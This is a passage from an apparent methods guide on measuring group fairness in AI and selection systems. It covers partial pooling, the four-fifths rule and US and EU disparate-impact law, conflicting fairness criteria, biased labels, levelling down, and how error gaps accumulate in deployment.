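For $d = 12\%$ and a margin of 2 points, that is about 2,600 items. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives a similar formula with 0.84 in place of 1.28, which reduces the number to about 1,900. But with 0.84, each of the two one-sided tests has an 80% chance of success, so both succeed only about 60% of the time. If the true gap is 1 point rather than zero, the test needs about 7,400 items, and the number grows without limit as the true gap approaches the margin.

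### Partial pooling for small groups

Some groups will never have enough data for these tests. Herlihy and colleagues divided a sample of 5,000 diabetes patients into 32 groups by race, age and gender. Eight groups had fewer than ten patients, and only six patients were Hispanic women over 80. Evaluators often drop such groups or merge them into "other", which hides how well the model works for them.

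Partial pooling keeps the small groups but moves their scores towards the average of all groups, on the assumption that an extreme score from a few cases is mostly luck. The simplest version estimates a group's true score as

$$\text{estimate} = \mu + w\,(\text{raw score}-\mu), \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over groups, $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true scores between groups, and $\sigma$ is the standard error of this group's score. Suppose the average is 80%, $\tau$ is 5 points, and a chatbot gives good answers to 12 of 20 Hausa-speaking women over 65, a raw score of 60%. With an average score of 80%, $\sigma^2$ is about $80 \times 20/20 = 80$, so

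$$w = \frac{25}{25+80} \approx 0.24, \qquad \text{estimate} = 80 - 0.24 \times 20 \approx 75\%.$$

With 400 women and the same raw score, $\sigma^2$ falls to 4, $w$ rises to 0.86 and the estimate is 63%. A group's estimate depends less on the other groups' scores when the group has more data.

Herlihy and colleagues used a more flexible version, a regression that predicts a group's score from its race, age and gender, plus medical facts such as earlier hospital visits. The final estimate can differ from this prediction if the group's own data are strong enough. They checked the estimates against true values known from a much larger set of records. Their method and two simpler forms of pooling were substantially more accurate than scoring each group separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Their confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained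 the true value about as often as they should.

That improvement is an average over groups, and pooling can make the estimate worse for a group that really is different. If the chatbot's true score for the older Hausa-speaking women is 60%, the estimate of 75% understates their 20-point shortfall by three-quarters. The formula's 95% interval, about 67% to 84%, doesn't include the true score, while the raw score's much wider Wilson interval, 39% to 78%, does. In simulations of school test results, *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) also found larger errors when a small group differed from the groups it borrowed from. In the speech-recognition data, pooling lowered the estimated error rate for black men, the group that the services transcribed worst.

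Pooling is less likely to hide a real weakness if each group's estimate borrows mainly from similar groups. The estimate for older Hausa-speaking women could borrow mainly from younger Hausa-speaking women and older Hausa-speaking men, so that a weakness in Hausa would still show. Evaluators should also publish the raw counts next to the pooled estimates. If the chatbot's true score for a group were 80%, it would give good answers to 12 or fewer of 20 people only about 3% of the time. Among 32 such groups, at least one result that low is likely by chance. Such a result for older Hausa-speaking women therefore doesn't prove that the chatbot fails them, but it is a good reason to test it with more of them.

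## Adverse-impact measures for selection decisions

Statistical tests can show that a gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but not that it is big enough to matter. American employment law has long had a measure for one kind of gap, the difference in how often a procedure selects people from different groups. The measure applies when a model's output decides or influences who gets a job, a loan or a university place. It applies to a résumé screener even if a recruiter makes the final choice, because the recruiter may read only the résumés that the screener ranks highest. Chatbots that answer questions are excluded because they don't choose among their users.

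A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who receive the favourable outcome. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group:

$$\text{impact ratio}_g = \frac{\text{selection rate}_g}{\text{highest selection rate of any group}}.$$

Under the four-fifths rule, a group's selection rate suggests adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest selection rate.

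Impact ratios usually compare real applicants, who differ in many ways, while résumé experiments change only the name. A screener that ignores names can still have an impact ratio of 0.6 for women if, for example, it rejects everyone with a career break and more women than men have taken one. The ratio can also be 1 even though the screener marks women down, if the women who applied were better qualified than the men. An employer therefore needs both impact ratios and résumé experiments.

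### From Griggs to the Uniform Guidelines

In the 1960s Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high-school diploma or a pass in general aptitude tests for its better jobs. According to the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of black men. The diploma requirement alone would have given black men an impact ratio of about 0.35.

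In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that such requirements can be illegal even if the employer doesn't intend to discriminate. The case concerned Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Lawyers call this kind of discrimination disparate impact, while disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their group. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. A case now has three steps:

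1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would work as well with less impact.

A low impact ratio is evidence for the first step only, so it doesn't prove illegal discrimination.

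The 80% figure comes from guidelines that California published in 1972. Four federal agencies adopted it in 1978 in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. One of the agencies was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. The Guidelines also describe how an employer can validate a test, which means gathering evidence that it measures or predicts job performance.

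### Three cases

The table shows three invented employers. The z-values come from the two-proportion z-test, with the standard error calculated from the combined selection rate, as is usual in adverse-impact work.

| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | 95% interval for the ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 0.75 | 0.57 to 0.98 | 2.1 |
| 12 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 0.75 | 0.41 to 1.37 | 0.9 |
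| 30,000 of 50,000 | 29,500 of 50,000 | 0.98 | 0.97 to 0.99 | 3.2 |

The first employer fails the four-fifths rule, and the gap is statistically significant. The second has the same selection rates, so it also fails, but it has so few applicants that the gap could easily be due to chance. The third passes the rule comfortably, yet its gap is the least likely of the three to be due to chance.

The intervals use the logarithm of the ratio, which has a standard error of roughly

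$$SE_{\ln} = \sqrt{\frac{1-r_1}{x_1}+\frac{1-r_2}{x_2}},$$

where $r$ is a group's selection rate and $x$ the number of people selected from it. The evaluator adds and subtracts $1.96 \times SE_{\ln}$, then converts back from logarithms. The second employer's interval includes ratios that would be disastrous for women and others that would favour them.

Small employers often fail the rule by chance. If 20 men and 20 women apply and each has a 50% chance of selection, the ratio will be below 0.8 for one sex or the other about 46% of the time. With 500 of each, this would almost never happen.

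### Combining size and significance

The Guidelines don't treat 0.8 as a strict cut-off. A ratio below it may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference isn't statistically significant. A ratio above it may count if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". An evaluator can combine the two like this:

| | Statistically significant | Not significant |
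|---|---|---|
| Ratio below 0.8 | Investigate the procedure | Collect more data before drawing a conclusion |
| Ratio of 0.8 or more | Ask whether the gap is large enough to matter | No sign of adverse impact, though only an equivalence test can support a claim of parity |

One way to judge practical significance is to count how many more women an employer would have selected if it had selected them at the same rate as men. The third employer would have selected 500 more, even though each woman's chance was only one percentage point lower than a man's. The first employer would have selected 15 more and the second three more.

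Another way is to check how few decisions would change the conclusion. If the first employer had chosen one more woman and one fewer man, the gap would not have been significant (z = 1.8). The ratio would still have been 0.78, so the result is a reason to look further but not a firm finding.

A federal appeals court used this check in *Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991), a case about a promotion exam for police officers. The exam was passed by 455 of 508 white candidates and 50 of 64 black candidates. The ratio of the black pass rate to the white pass rate was 0.87, and z was 2.7. The court decided that the exam results didn't establish a disparate impact, partly because z would have dropped below 2 if two more black candidates had passed.

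### Objections to the 0.8 threshold

The most obvious objection is that 0.8 is arbitrary. Two companies with ratios of 0.79 and 0.81 treat women almost identically, but only the first fails. The agencies that issued the Guidelines answered that the rule was meant to direct their attention to serious differences, not to define discrimination legally. This is a fair defence of the rule as a guide for investigators with limited time. The defence is weaker when a vendor uses 0.8 as a design target, as the assessment company pymetrics has done, because a model that just passes can still leave a large gap in selection rates.

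A process with several stages can pass the four-fifths rule at every stage and fail it overall. If women have a ratio of 0.9 at each of three stages, their overall ratio is $0.9^3$, or about 0.73. The reverse happened in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Black candidates for promotion passed a written exam at 68% of the white rate, but the state then promoted 22.9% of the black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones. The Supreme Court ruled that the final result didn't excuse the exam, because the exam had already shut out individual black candidates. An employer that uses a model for the first screening should therefore calculate the ratio for that stage as well as for the whole process.

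The ratio also depends on who applies. An employer that discourages women from applying may get a few outstanding female applicants and a ratio above 1, while a recruitment drive that attracts many inexperienced women may lower the ratio. The Guidelines allow for both situations, but the evaluator has to know about them, because the selection rates don't show them.

Employers can fix a low ratio by changing the test or the cut-off for everyone. The 1991 law forbids them to adjust test scores or set different cut-offs by race or sex, so a company can't lower the pass mark only for women.

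### Why the ratio misleads on accuracy

The four-fifths rule can miss large differences in error rates when it is applied to benchmark scores. Suppose a model answers 99% of questions correctly in English and 97% in Hindi. The ratio is 0.98, well above the 0.8 threshold, but Hindi speakers get three times as many wrong answers. The Hindi score could fall to 79.2% before it reached the threshold, and the error rate would then be about 21 times the English one.

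The problem is that a ratio of successes behaves very differently from a ratio of failures:

| Outcome | Group A | Group B | Ratio of successes, B to A | Ratio of failures, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets an interview | 60% | 45% | 0.75 | 1.4 |
| Gets a correct answer | 99% | 97% | 0.98 | 3.0 |
| Gets a scholarship | 3% | 1% | 0.33 | 1.02 |

The last two rows both have a gap of two points. The ratio of success rates stays close to 1 when nearly everyone succeeds, however the few failures are split between the groups, but even a tiny gap can move it far from 1 when almost nobody succeeds.

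For rare errors, it is better to report the error rates and their ratio. The odds ratio is another option, because it doesn't depend on which outcome counts as success. A group's odds are its successes divided by its failures, so the second row gives

$$\frac{99/1}{97/3} \approx 3.1.$$

The odds ratio in the scholarship row is also 3.1. But odds ratios are harder to explain to the public, and readers often mistake them for ratios of probabilities.

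The effect also matters for hiring models. If a model's selection rate for interviews is two percentage points lower for women than for men, the impact ratio for women is 0.97 when it selects 60% of the men, but 0.6 when it selects only 5%. This is another reason to test a hiring model at the employer's real acceptance rate.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is the best-known attempt to make employers publish impact ratios. Employers that use an automated tool to make or substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions must get an independent audit every year, publish a summary of it and notify candidates. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although the figure might help someone suing under a different law.

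Many tools give scores rather than decisions. For these, the city uses a scoring rate, which is the share of a group scoring above the median for everyone in the sample. The impact ratio is a group's scoring rate divided by the highest group's. But few employers interview half of all applicants. Here is an invented case with 500 men and 500 women:

| Cut-off | Men above it | Women above it | Impact ratio |
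|---|---|---|---|
| Median, as in the city's method | 260 | 240 | 0.92 |
| Top 10%, as the employer uses the tool | 65 | 35 | 0.54 |

The published ratio looks fine, while women are only about half as likely as men to get an interview.

The audit must report ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. As in *Gender Shades*, results for the combined groups can show a disparity that the separate results understate. Suppose 200 each of white men, white women, black men and black women apply, and the tool selects half of each group except black women, of whom it selects 35%. The ratio is 0.85 for women overall and for black applicants overall, but 0.70 for black women.

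Misleading comparisons also become more likely as the number of groups grows. If a group has only three people and the tool selects all of them, every other group's rate is compared with that group's 100%. The city lets auditors leave out the ratios of groups that make up less than 2% of the data, but they must still report the size and selection rate of each such group. An audit can also combine data from several employers that use the same tool. The combined ratio may then differ from the ratio at any one employer, and can even show the opposite disparity, an effect known as Simpson's paradox.

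In a 2024 study of compliance, Lucas Wright of Cornell University and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers. The students found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because some don't use such tools and others can decide that a tool plays too small a part in their decisions to be covered. The researchers called this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell a violation from an exemption.

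New York's state comptroller, who audits public agencies, found in December 2025 that enforcement was also weak. The city department in charge had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors identified at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints, and applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool if they don't know it exists.

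### American law in December 2026

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability and to begin removing it from their rules. According to the order, as quoted by the Justice Department, such liability creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of illegal discrimination wherever outcomes differ between groups.

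In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that gives legal advice to the executive branch, went further and concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring rules but kept the requirement that tests be related to the job.

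The Guidelines are still in force but may soon be withdrawn. On October 16, 2026, the EEOC and the Justice Department each sent the White House a rule to withdraw them. Both rules were still awaiting approval in early December, according to the government's list of pending rules, *Executive Order Review Search Results*. The EEOC also voted that month to withdraw its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records, as Colvin reported in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026). That guidance is separate from the Guidelines, and withdrawing it doesn't affect the four-fifths rule.

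Title VII will remain in force even when the Guidelines are gone. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains that workers and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact cases, and employers can still defend themselves by showing business necessity. Employers would lose the official instructions for validating a test. It is not yet known whether courts will continue to treat the Guidelines' methods as persuasive. An agency's view of a statute doesn't bind a court, but according to CBS News, the opinion will probably make it harder for workers to succeed with claims they take to the EEOC.

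Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) describes how the opinion has complicated employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for adverse impact. The National Law Review advises them to continue testing and keep their records, preferably under a lawyer's supervision so that the analysis stays confidential. A separate proposal would end the Guidelines' record-keeping requirements. Without records of applicants' sex and race, neither the employer nor a court could calculate an impact ratio.

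The best-known private case against hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40, sued Workday in 2023 after more than 100 rejections from employers that used its platform. In 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of those employers, so vendors may face liability as well as their customers. In May 2025 the judge let the age-discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

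That claim relies on a separate age-discrimination law, which also allows disparate-impact cases. The Office of Legal Counsel expressly left that law out of its opinion. The Uniform Guidelines don't cover age either, though the ratio is calculated the same way.

Some states are moving in the opposite direction from the federal government. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that discriminates in effect, even unintentionally. California's October 2025 rules apply the state's discrimination law to automated hiring tools, and employers can use their bias testing as evidence in their defence. A company that hires in several states may therefore need impact ratios regardless of federal policy.

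### The dispute over disparate impact

The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the threat of liability pushes employers to make decisions based on race. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), about promotion exams in the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut. On the exam for lieutenants, 25 of 43 white candidates and 6 of 19 black candidates passed, so the pass rate for black candidates was 0.54 times the rate for white candidates. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit, and firefighters who had done well sued. The Supreme Court ruled for them because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case.

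The office adds that nearly every job requirement disadvantages some group, so an employer who wants to be safe has a reason to hire by quota. It also considers the Guidelines too burdensome. They list 34 essential items of documentation for one type of validation study alone.

It proposes using disparate impact only to detect likely intentional discrimination. Employers would need to show only that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose, and courts would presume that aptitude tests and similar requirements are related to the job. Workers would have to prove that the practice itself caused the gap and that an equally effective alternative exists.

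Defenders of disparate-impact law reply that it has never banned gaps between groups as such. The National Women's Law Center (2026), responding to the opinion, emphasises that an employer can keep a test with a large impact if the test predicts who will do the job well. White men can bring these cases too, and removing a pointless requirement helps everyone it excluded. The centre also notes that in 1991 Congress deliberately put the burden of proving a business justification on employers.

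This last point seems to be the weakest part of the office's case. A general presumption that tests are job-related is hard to reconcile with a statute that makes the employer demonstrate that they are. The worry about incentives is more serious, since New Haven threw out an exam because of the racial pattern in its results. But *Ricci* shows that Title VII already gives people a remedy when an employer overreacts.

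The disagreement has large consequences for AI. Burrows (2026) argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that a model can reject qualified people for reasons that not even the employer can explain. Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, sees disparate impact as one of the few legal incentives to check that such tools work. In 2021 the agency used disparate impact to win a settlement for women whom a trucking company had rejected because of a test. The company had no evidence that the test was related to the job, and many of the women had already worked successfully as truck drivers.

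Under the traditional reading, an employer whose résumé screener has a ratio of 0.6 needs evidence that people with high scores do better work. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, it might be enough that screening résumés is a sensible way to choose whom to interview, a standard many employers could meet without testing the model.

### Indirect discrimination in Europe

European Union law has a similar concept called indirect discrimination. An apparently neutral rule is illegal if it puts one sex or ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Britain's Equality Act 2010 has a similar test. These laws cover many services as well as jobs, so they can apply to a model used to decide on loans.

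Neither system has a four-fifths rule. In the *Seymour-Smith* case, two British women challenged a rule that workers needed two years with an employer before they could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition, a ratio of 0.89. The European Court of Justice said in 1999 that these figures didn't appear to show a considerable difference, but that a smaller gap could count if it persisted for a long time. In 2000 Britain's highest court decided that the gap had persisted long enough to count, but upheld the rule because the government had adequately justified it.

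## Working out what a gap means

A statistically significant gap may not show that a system treats a group unfairly, and a system can serve one group badly even when scores are equal across groups. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) explains how both can happen. The paper covers models that predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient has a disease, but much of the reasoning also applies to chatbots.

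### A gap that no model could close

The team considers the best possible model, one that always gives the correct probability of the outcome based on the information it has. Whether this model scores equally in two groups depends on how the groups differ. Pfohl and colleagues use causal diagrams to describe four basic differences:

| Difference between the groups | Technical name | Example |
|---|---|---|
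| They have different characteristics, but the same characteristics mean the same risk | Covariate shift | One group has more smokers |
| The same characteristics mean a different risk | Outcome shift | One group also breathes dirtier air, which the model has no data on |
| The condition is more common in one group but looks the same in both | Label shift | Malaria is more common in one region |
| The condition is equally common but looks different | Presentation shift | A rash looks different on darker skin |

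Real groups often differ in several of these ways. We cannot expect even the best possible model to score equally in both groups in any of these cases.

Here is an invented example of covariate shift. A model predicts a disease from a patient's age alone. In both groups being compared, the disease affects 5% of young people and 70% of old people. The most accurate prediction is "healthy" for the young, which is right 95% of the time, and "ill" for the old, which is right 70% of the time.

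| | Young | Old | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| Group B | 50% | 50% | 82.5% |

The model treats people of the same age identically, and no other model with the same information could be more accurate. The 7.5-point gap comes entirely from age.

Pfohl and colleagues recommend a controlled evaluation to detect such cases. The evaluator reweights the whole population to match one group's mix, then compares the result with that group's actual score. If we reweight everyone so that half are old, as in group B, accuracy is also 82.5%:

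$$T_B = 82.5\% - 82.5\% = 0.$$

Age therefore explains group B's lower score. An evaluator can balance the groups on other things too:

| Balance the groups on | The gap should disappear if |
|---|---|
| The information the model uses | The same information means the same risk in both groups |
| The true outcome | The condition looks the same in both groups |
| The model's risk score | A given score means the same risk in both groups |

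The first two rows assume that the model doesn't use group membership itself.

The team tried this on Californian census records, predicting who earns more than $50,000 and which people on low incomes have public health insurance. Balancing the groups on the information the model used explained more of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups for income than for insurance. Giving the model people's race or ethnicity also improved the insurance predictions for nearly every group. This suggests that the same recorded facts relate differently to insurance coverage in different groups, so a single rule for everyone fits some groups poorly.

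A controlled evaluation can also hide a model's faults. Suppose a model does poorly on old patients because its developer collected few of their records. If group B has more old patients, the model does worse on group B, but the gap disappears after balancing on age. Better data would still help group B. Pfohl and colleagues leave open the moral question of which differences an evaluator should adjust for at all. If one group is sicker because it lives in worse housing, adjusting for sickness makes the gap disappear without improving how well the group is served.

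### People missing from the data

So far, the test data have represented the people who will use the system. Selection bias occurs when some people are more likely than others to be in the data. Suppose 20% of men and 20% of women have a disease, but doctors diagnose only half of the women who have it, and the undiagnosed women are left out of the data. For every 1,000 women, the data contain 800 healthy women and 100 ill ones, so the disease seems to affect 11% of women. A model trained on these data will underestimate women's risk by almost half, but its predictions will look accurate for both sexes when tested on the same data.

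The harm from selection depends on what determines who gets into the data. If only people's characteristics or group matter, the best possible model that uses both still gives correct probabilities for everyone. If only the outcome matters, the probabilities are wrong, but a given score still means the same risk in every group. If the outcome matters together with group or other characteristics, as in the example, a score can mean different risks for different groups. Neither ordinary disaggregated scores nor controlled evaluations reliably reveal this without assumptions about how people entered the data.

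Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators state their causal assumptions, use knowledge of the subject to decide what to balance on, and report controlled results alongside the ordinary ones.

### Why fairness criteria conflict

Suppose that in the pilot of the health-advice assistant for Nigeria and Niger, 10% of English messages and 30% of Hausa messages describe an emergency, perhaps because Hausa speakers live further from a clinic and write only when they are seriously ill. These shares are the groups' base rates. In both languages, the assistant recognises 80% of emergencies (its sensitivity) and correctly treats 90% of other cases as not urgent (its specificity).

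| Per 1,000 messages | English | Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies recognised | 80 of 100 (80%) | 240 of 300 (80%) |
| Other cases handled correctly | 810 of 900 (90%) | 630 of 700 (90%) |
| All cases handled correctly | 890 (89%) | 870 (87%) |
| Warnings that are right | 80 of 170 (47%) | 240 of 310 (77%) |

The assistant is two points more accurate in English and its warnings are 30 points more reliable in Hausa, but its sensitivity and specificity are the same in both languages. The differences in accuracy and reliability come entirely from the base rates.

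The company can't simply fix the unreliable English warnings and keep everything else equal. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that links a group's base rate $p$, its false-positive and false-negative rates, and its positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of warnings that are right:

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times (1-FNR).$$

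For the English warnings to be right 77% of the time with the same sensitivity, the false-positive rate in English would have to be

$$\frac{0.1}{0.9} \times \frac{0.226}{0.774} \times 0.8 \approx 2.6\%.$$

The false-positive rate would still be 10% in Hausa, so a Hausa speaker without an emergency would be almost four times as likely to get a needless warning. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) states more generally that groups with different base rates can have equal sensitivity and equal PPV only if their false-positive rates differ.

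Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for models that give probabilities. They considered three conditions:

1. Scores are calibrated in each group, so that about 30% of the people with a score of 30% have the outcome.
2. People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
3. People who don't have it also get the same average score in both groups.

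All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the model predicts perfectly. Even coming close to all three requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

A difference in recidivism rates explains much of the dispute about COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica reported that it wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Others replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Both claims could be true because the recidivism rate in the data was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones.

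An evaluator has to choose the criterion that fits the harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false-negative rates for screening tests that lead to a second look, equal false-positive rates for decisions to detain people, and calibration for scores that doctors interpret. For the health assistant, missed emergencies are the most serious error, so sensitivity should probably come first.

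Error rates can also mislead. If another 300 Hausa speakers ask about obviously minor complaints and the assistant handles them all correctly, the false-positive rate falls from 70 in 700 (10%) to 70 in 1,000 (7%), although the same 70 people still get needless warnings. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) makes this point about defendants and argues that a false-positive rate is a poor measure of how well a group fares. It also shows that calibration alone doesn't rule out discrimination.

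### When the correct answers are biased

A test can't detect unfairness that is built into the answers it treats as correct. American hospitals use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that offer extra care, such as dedicated nurses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one such algorithm using the records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital using it automatically selected patients who scored in the top 3%. The aim was to find the people with the greatest health needs, but the developer had trained the algorithm to predict medical spending.

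| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Actual spending, among the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions, at the cut-off for selection | 4.8 | 3.8 |

At the same score, black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, but an evaluator who compared the scores with spending would have found almost no gap. Spending on a black patient was $1,801 a year lower than on a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for this, including practical barriers to getting care and lower trust between patients and doctors. They simulated replacing the healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

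The algorithm already left out race, but changing the outcome it predicted helped. The researchers trained new algorithms on the same data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted spending and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Predicting a combination of health and spending reduced the excess illness among black patients at the same score by 84%.

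When the recorded answers are biased, a worsening gap can even look like progress. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested models that outline parts of a picture, after deliberately corrupting some of the correct answers. As the corruption rose from 50% to 75%, the gap measured against the corrupted answers fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points, but the gap measured against the clean answers grew from 5.5 to 17.0. Evaluators seldom have the clean answers, so they need to ask people who know the subject whether the recorded answers measure what matters.

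### Locating the cause

It makes sense to check the test before the model, because a faulty test can make every later comparison wrong:

1. **Items.** Local experts read a sample of questions and answers from each group. They look for translation errors and for answers that stand in for something else, as spending did for health.
2. **Grader.** People regrade a sample from each group, since a grader may be stricter or more lenient in one language.
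3. **Group make-up.** The evaluator compares the groups' topics, difficulty and other relevant characteristics, then balances them. In extreme cases this reverses the gap, as in Simpson's paradox.
4. **Base rates.** The evaluator compares how common the outcome is in each group and reports sensitivity and specificity separately.
5. **Model.** If a gap remains, the evaluator changes one thing at a time, such as the language of the prompt or the training data.

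Suppose the assistant misses 16 of 400 emergencies in English (4%) and 40 of the same 400 in Hausa (10%). Doctors who speak both languages find that 6 of the Hausa misses had mistranslated symptoms, and that in 8 others the assistant gave the right advice but the grader didn't recognise it. They check the English misses and a sample of the correct answers just as carefully and find no mistakes. After the company removes the 6 mistranslated cases from both versions and corrects the 8 grades, the assistant has missed 16 of 394 in English and 26 of 394 in Hausa, so the gap shrinks from 6 points to about 2.5. The company should run the paired test again, because the smaller gap may no longer be significant. Group make-up and base rates can't explain what remains, since both languages have the same cases. To see whether the assistant has trouble understanding Hausa, the company could have it read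 the 26 cases in English and answer in Hausa.

Base rates need more attention when the groups have different cases. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) separates a gap into a part due to base rates and a part due to the model by recalculating the scores as if both groups had the same base rate. Base rates had a large effect in a public sample of intensive-care data. But they don't fully explain every gap. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) examined models that detect enlarged hearts. Across groups of patients, accuracy ranged from 61% to 92%, and the share with an enlarged heart ranged from 8% to 61%. Sensitivity, which doesn't depend directly on that share, still ranged from 10% to 98%.

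A gap can also have several causes, so finding one doesn't rule out others. *KAISEN* (2026) describes an audit that classifies gaps in medical models as coming from the model or from faulty labels. The audit was right every time when the researchers planted one cause. In a smaller follow-up with six runs, they planted both, and the audit attributed the gap to the model in four runs and to the labels in two, so an evaluator relying on it would have missed one of the two causes each time.

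### Closing a gap by lowering the better score

Once the company knows that the assistant itself is worse in Hausa, it will want to close the gap. Suppose it has these options:

| Version | Emergencies recognised in English | Emergencies recognised in Hausa | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| First update | 80% | 80% | None |
| Second update | 94% | 86% | 8 points |

The first update eliminates the gap by missing twice as many emergencies in English, and does nothing for Hausa speakers. The second is better for everyone, but a report that gave only the gap would make it look worse than the first.

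Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call the first approach "levelling down". They explain that software for making models fairer often searches for the most accurate model that scores equally across groups. The way to equalise scores with the least loss of accuracy is usually to change the model's least certain decisions in both groups, which raises the lower score and reduces the higher one. They ran standard examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, and in both, results got worse for the better-served group. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) tested an image-analysis method that tries to remove information about the group from what a model learns. It helped the disadvantaged group where images clearly revealed group membership, but made results substantially worse for both groups where they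 didn't.

Something similar happened when Meta changed its advertising system under a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department. Meta now adjusts its bids for housing adverts so that the mix of people who see them is closer to the mix of people eligible to. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran 36 pairs of identical adverts, with one advert in each pair using this system and the other not. The system generally reduced the disparities that the settlement measures, but the adverts reached 9.82% fewer people on average. In four of six tests with an advert for a hair product, both groups being compared saw it less. The two adverts in a pair went to different audiences, so competition from other advertisers may have affected some results. The loss was avoidable, because splitting the budget between groups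 reached more people in every group than Meta's system did.

A lower score for the better-served group can be justified if the change that causes it improves results for another group, for example if the company moves some of its testers from English to Hausa. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to losses that help nobody. Someone who values equality for its own sake could still defend the first update, but would have to explain to English speakers why the assistant should miss more of their emergencies.

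Many people don't insist on equal scores either. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to rate the fairness of imaginary models that detect cancer in patients of two races. Participants preferred equal accuracy when models trained separately for each race did equally well, or when they weren't told how the separate models did. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants tended to rate a combined model as fairer if it kept the difference. The researchers recruited mainly through university mailing lists and data-science groups, so the public may judge differently. But the result is a good reason to publish what is known about a gap's cause, since readers may otherwise assume a cause.

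Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum level of performance for every group instead of requiring equal scores. *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (2026), which studies models of how students learn, applies similar minimums to each group's predicted knowledge. If the health assistant had to recognise at least 85% of emergencies in each language, only the second update would pass. Checking this requires each group's score, not just the gap.

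## How small differences add up across deployments

A gap of one percentage point on a test can grow in several ways once a system is deployed. People may use the system millions of times, go through a decision with several stages, or give an agent a task with dozens of steps. Errors today can also change who uses the system next year. Each way has its own formula and conditions.

### Many uses

If a group uses a system $N$ times with error rate $e_1$, and a better-served group has error rate $e_2$, then

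$$\text{extra errors} = N(e_1-e_2).$$

Suppose the health-advice assistant for Nigeria and Niger misses 6.5% of emergencies in Hausa and 4% in English. If it receives 40,000 emergency messages in Hausa a year, it will miss 1,000 more than it would at the English rate. The uncertainty also grows with the number of messages. If the confidence interval for the gap runs from 0.5 to 4.5 percentage points, the true number of additional missed emergencies could be anywhere from 200 to 1,800 a year.

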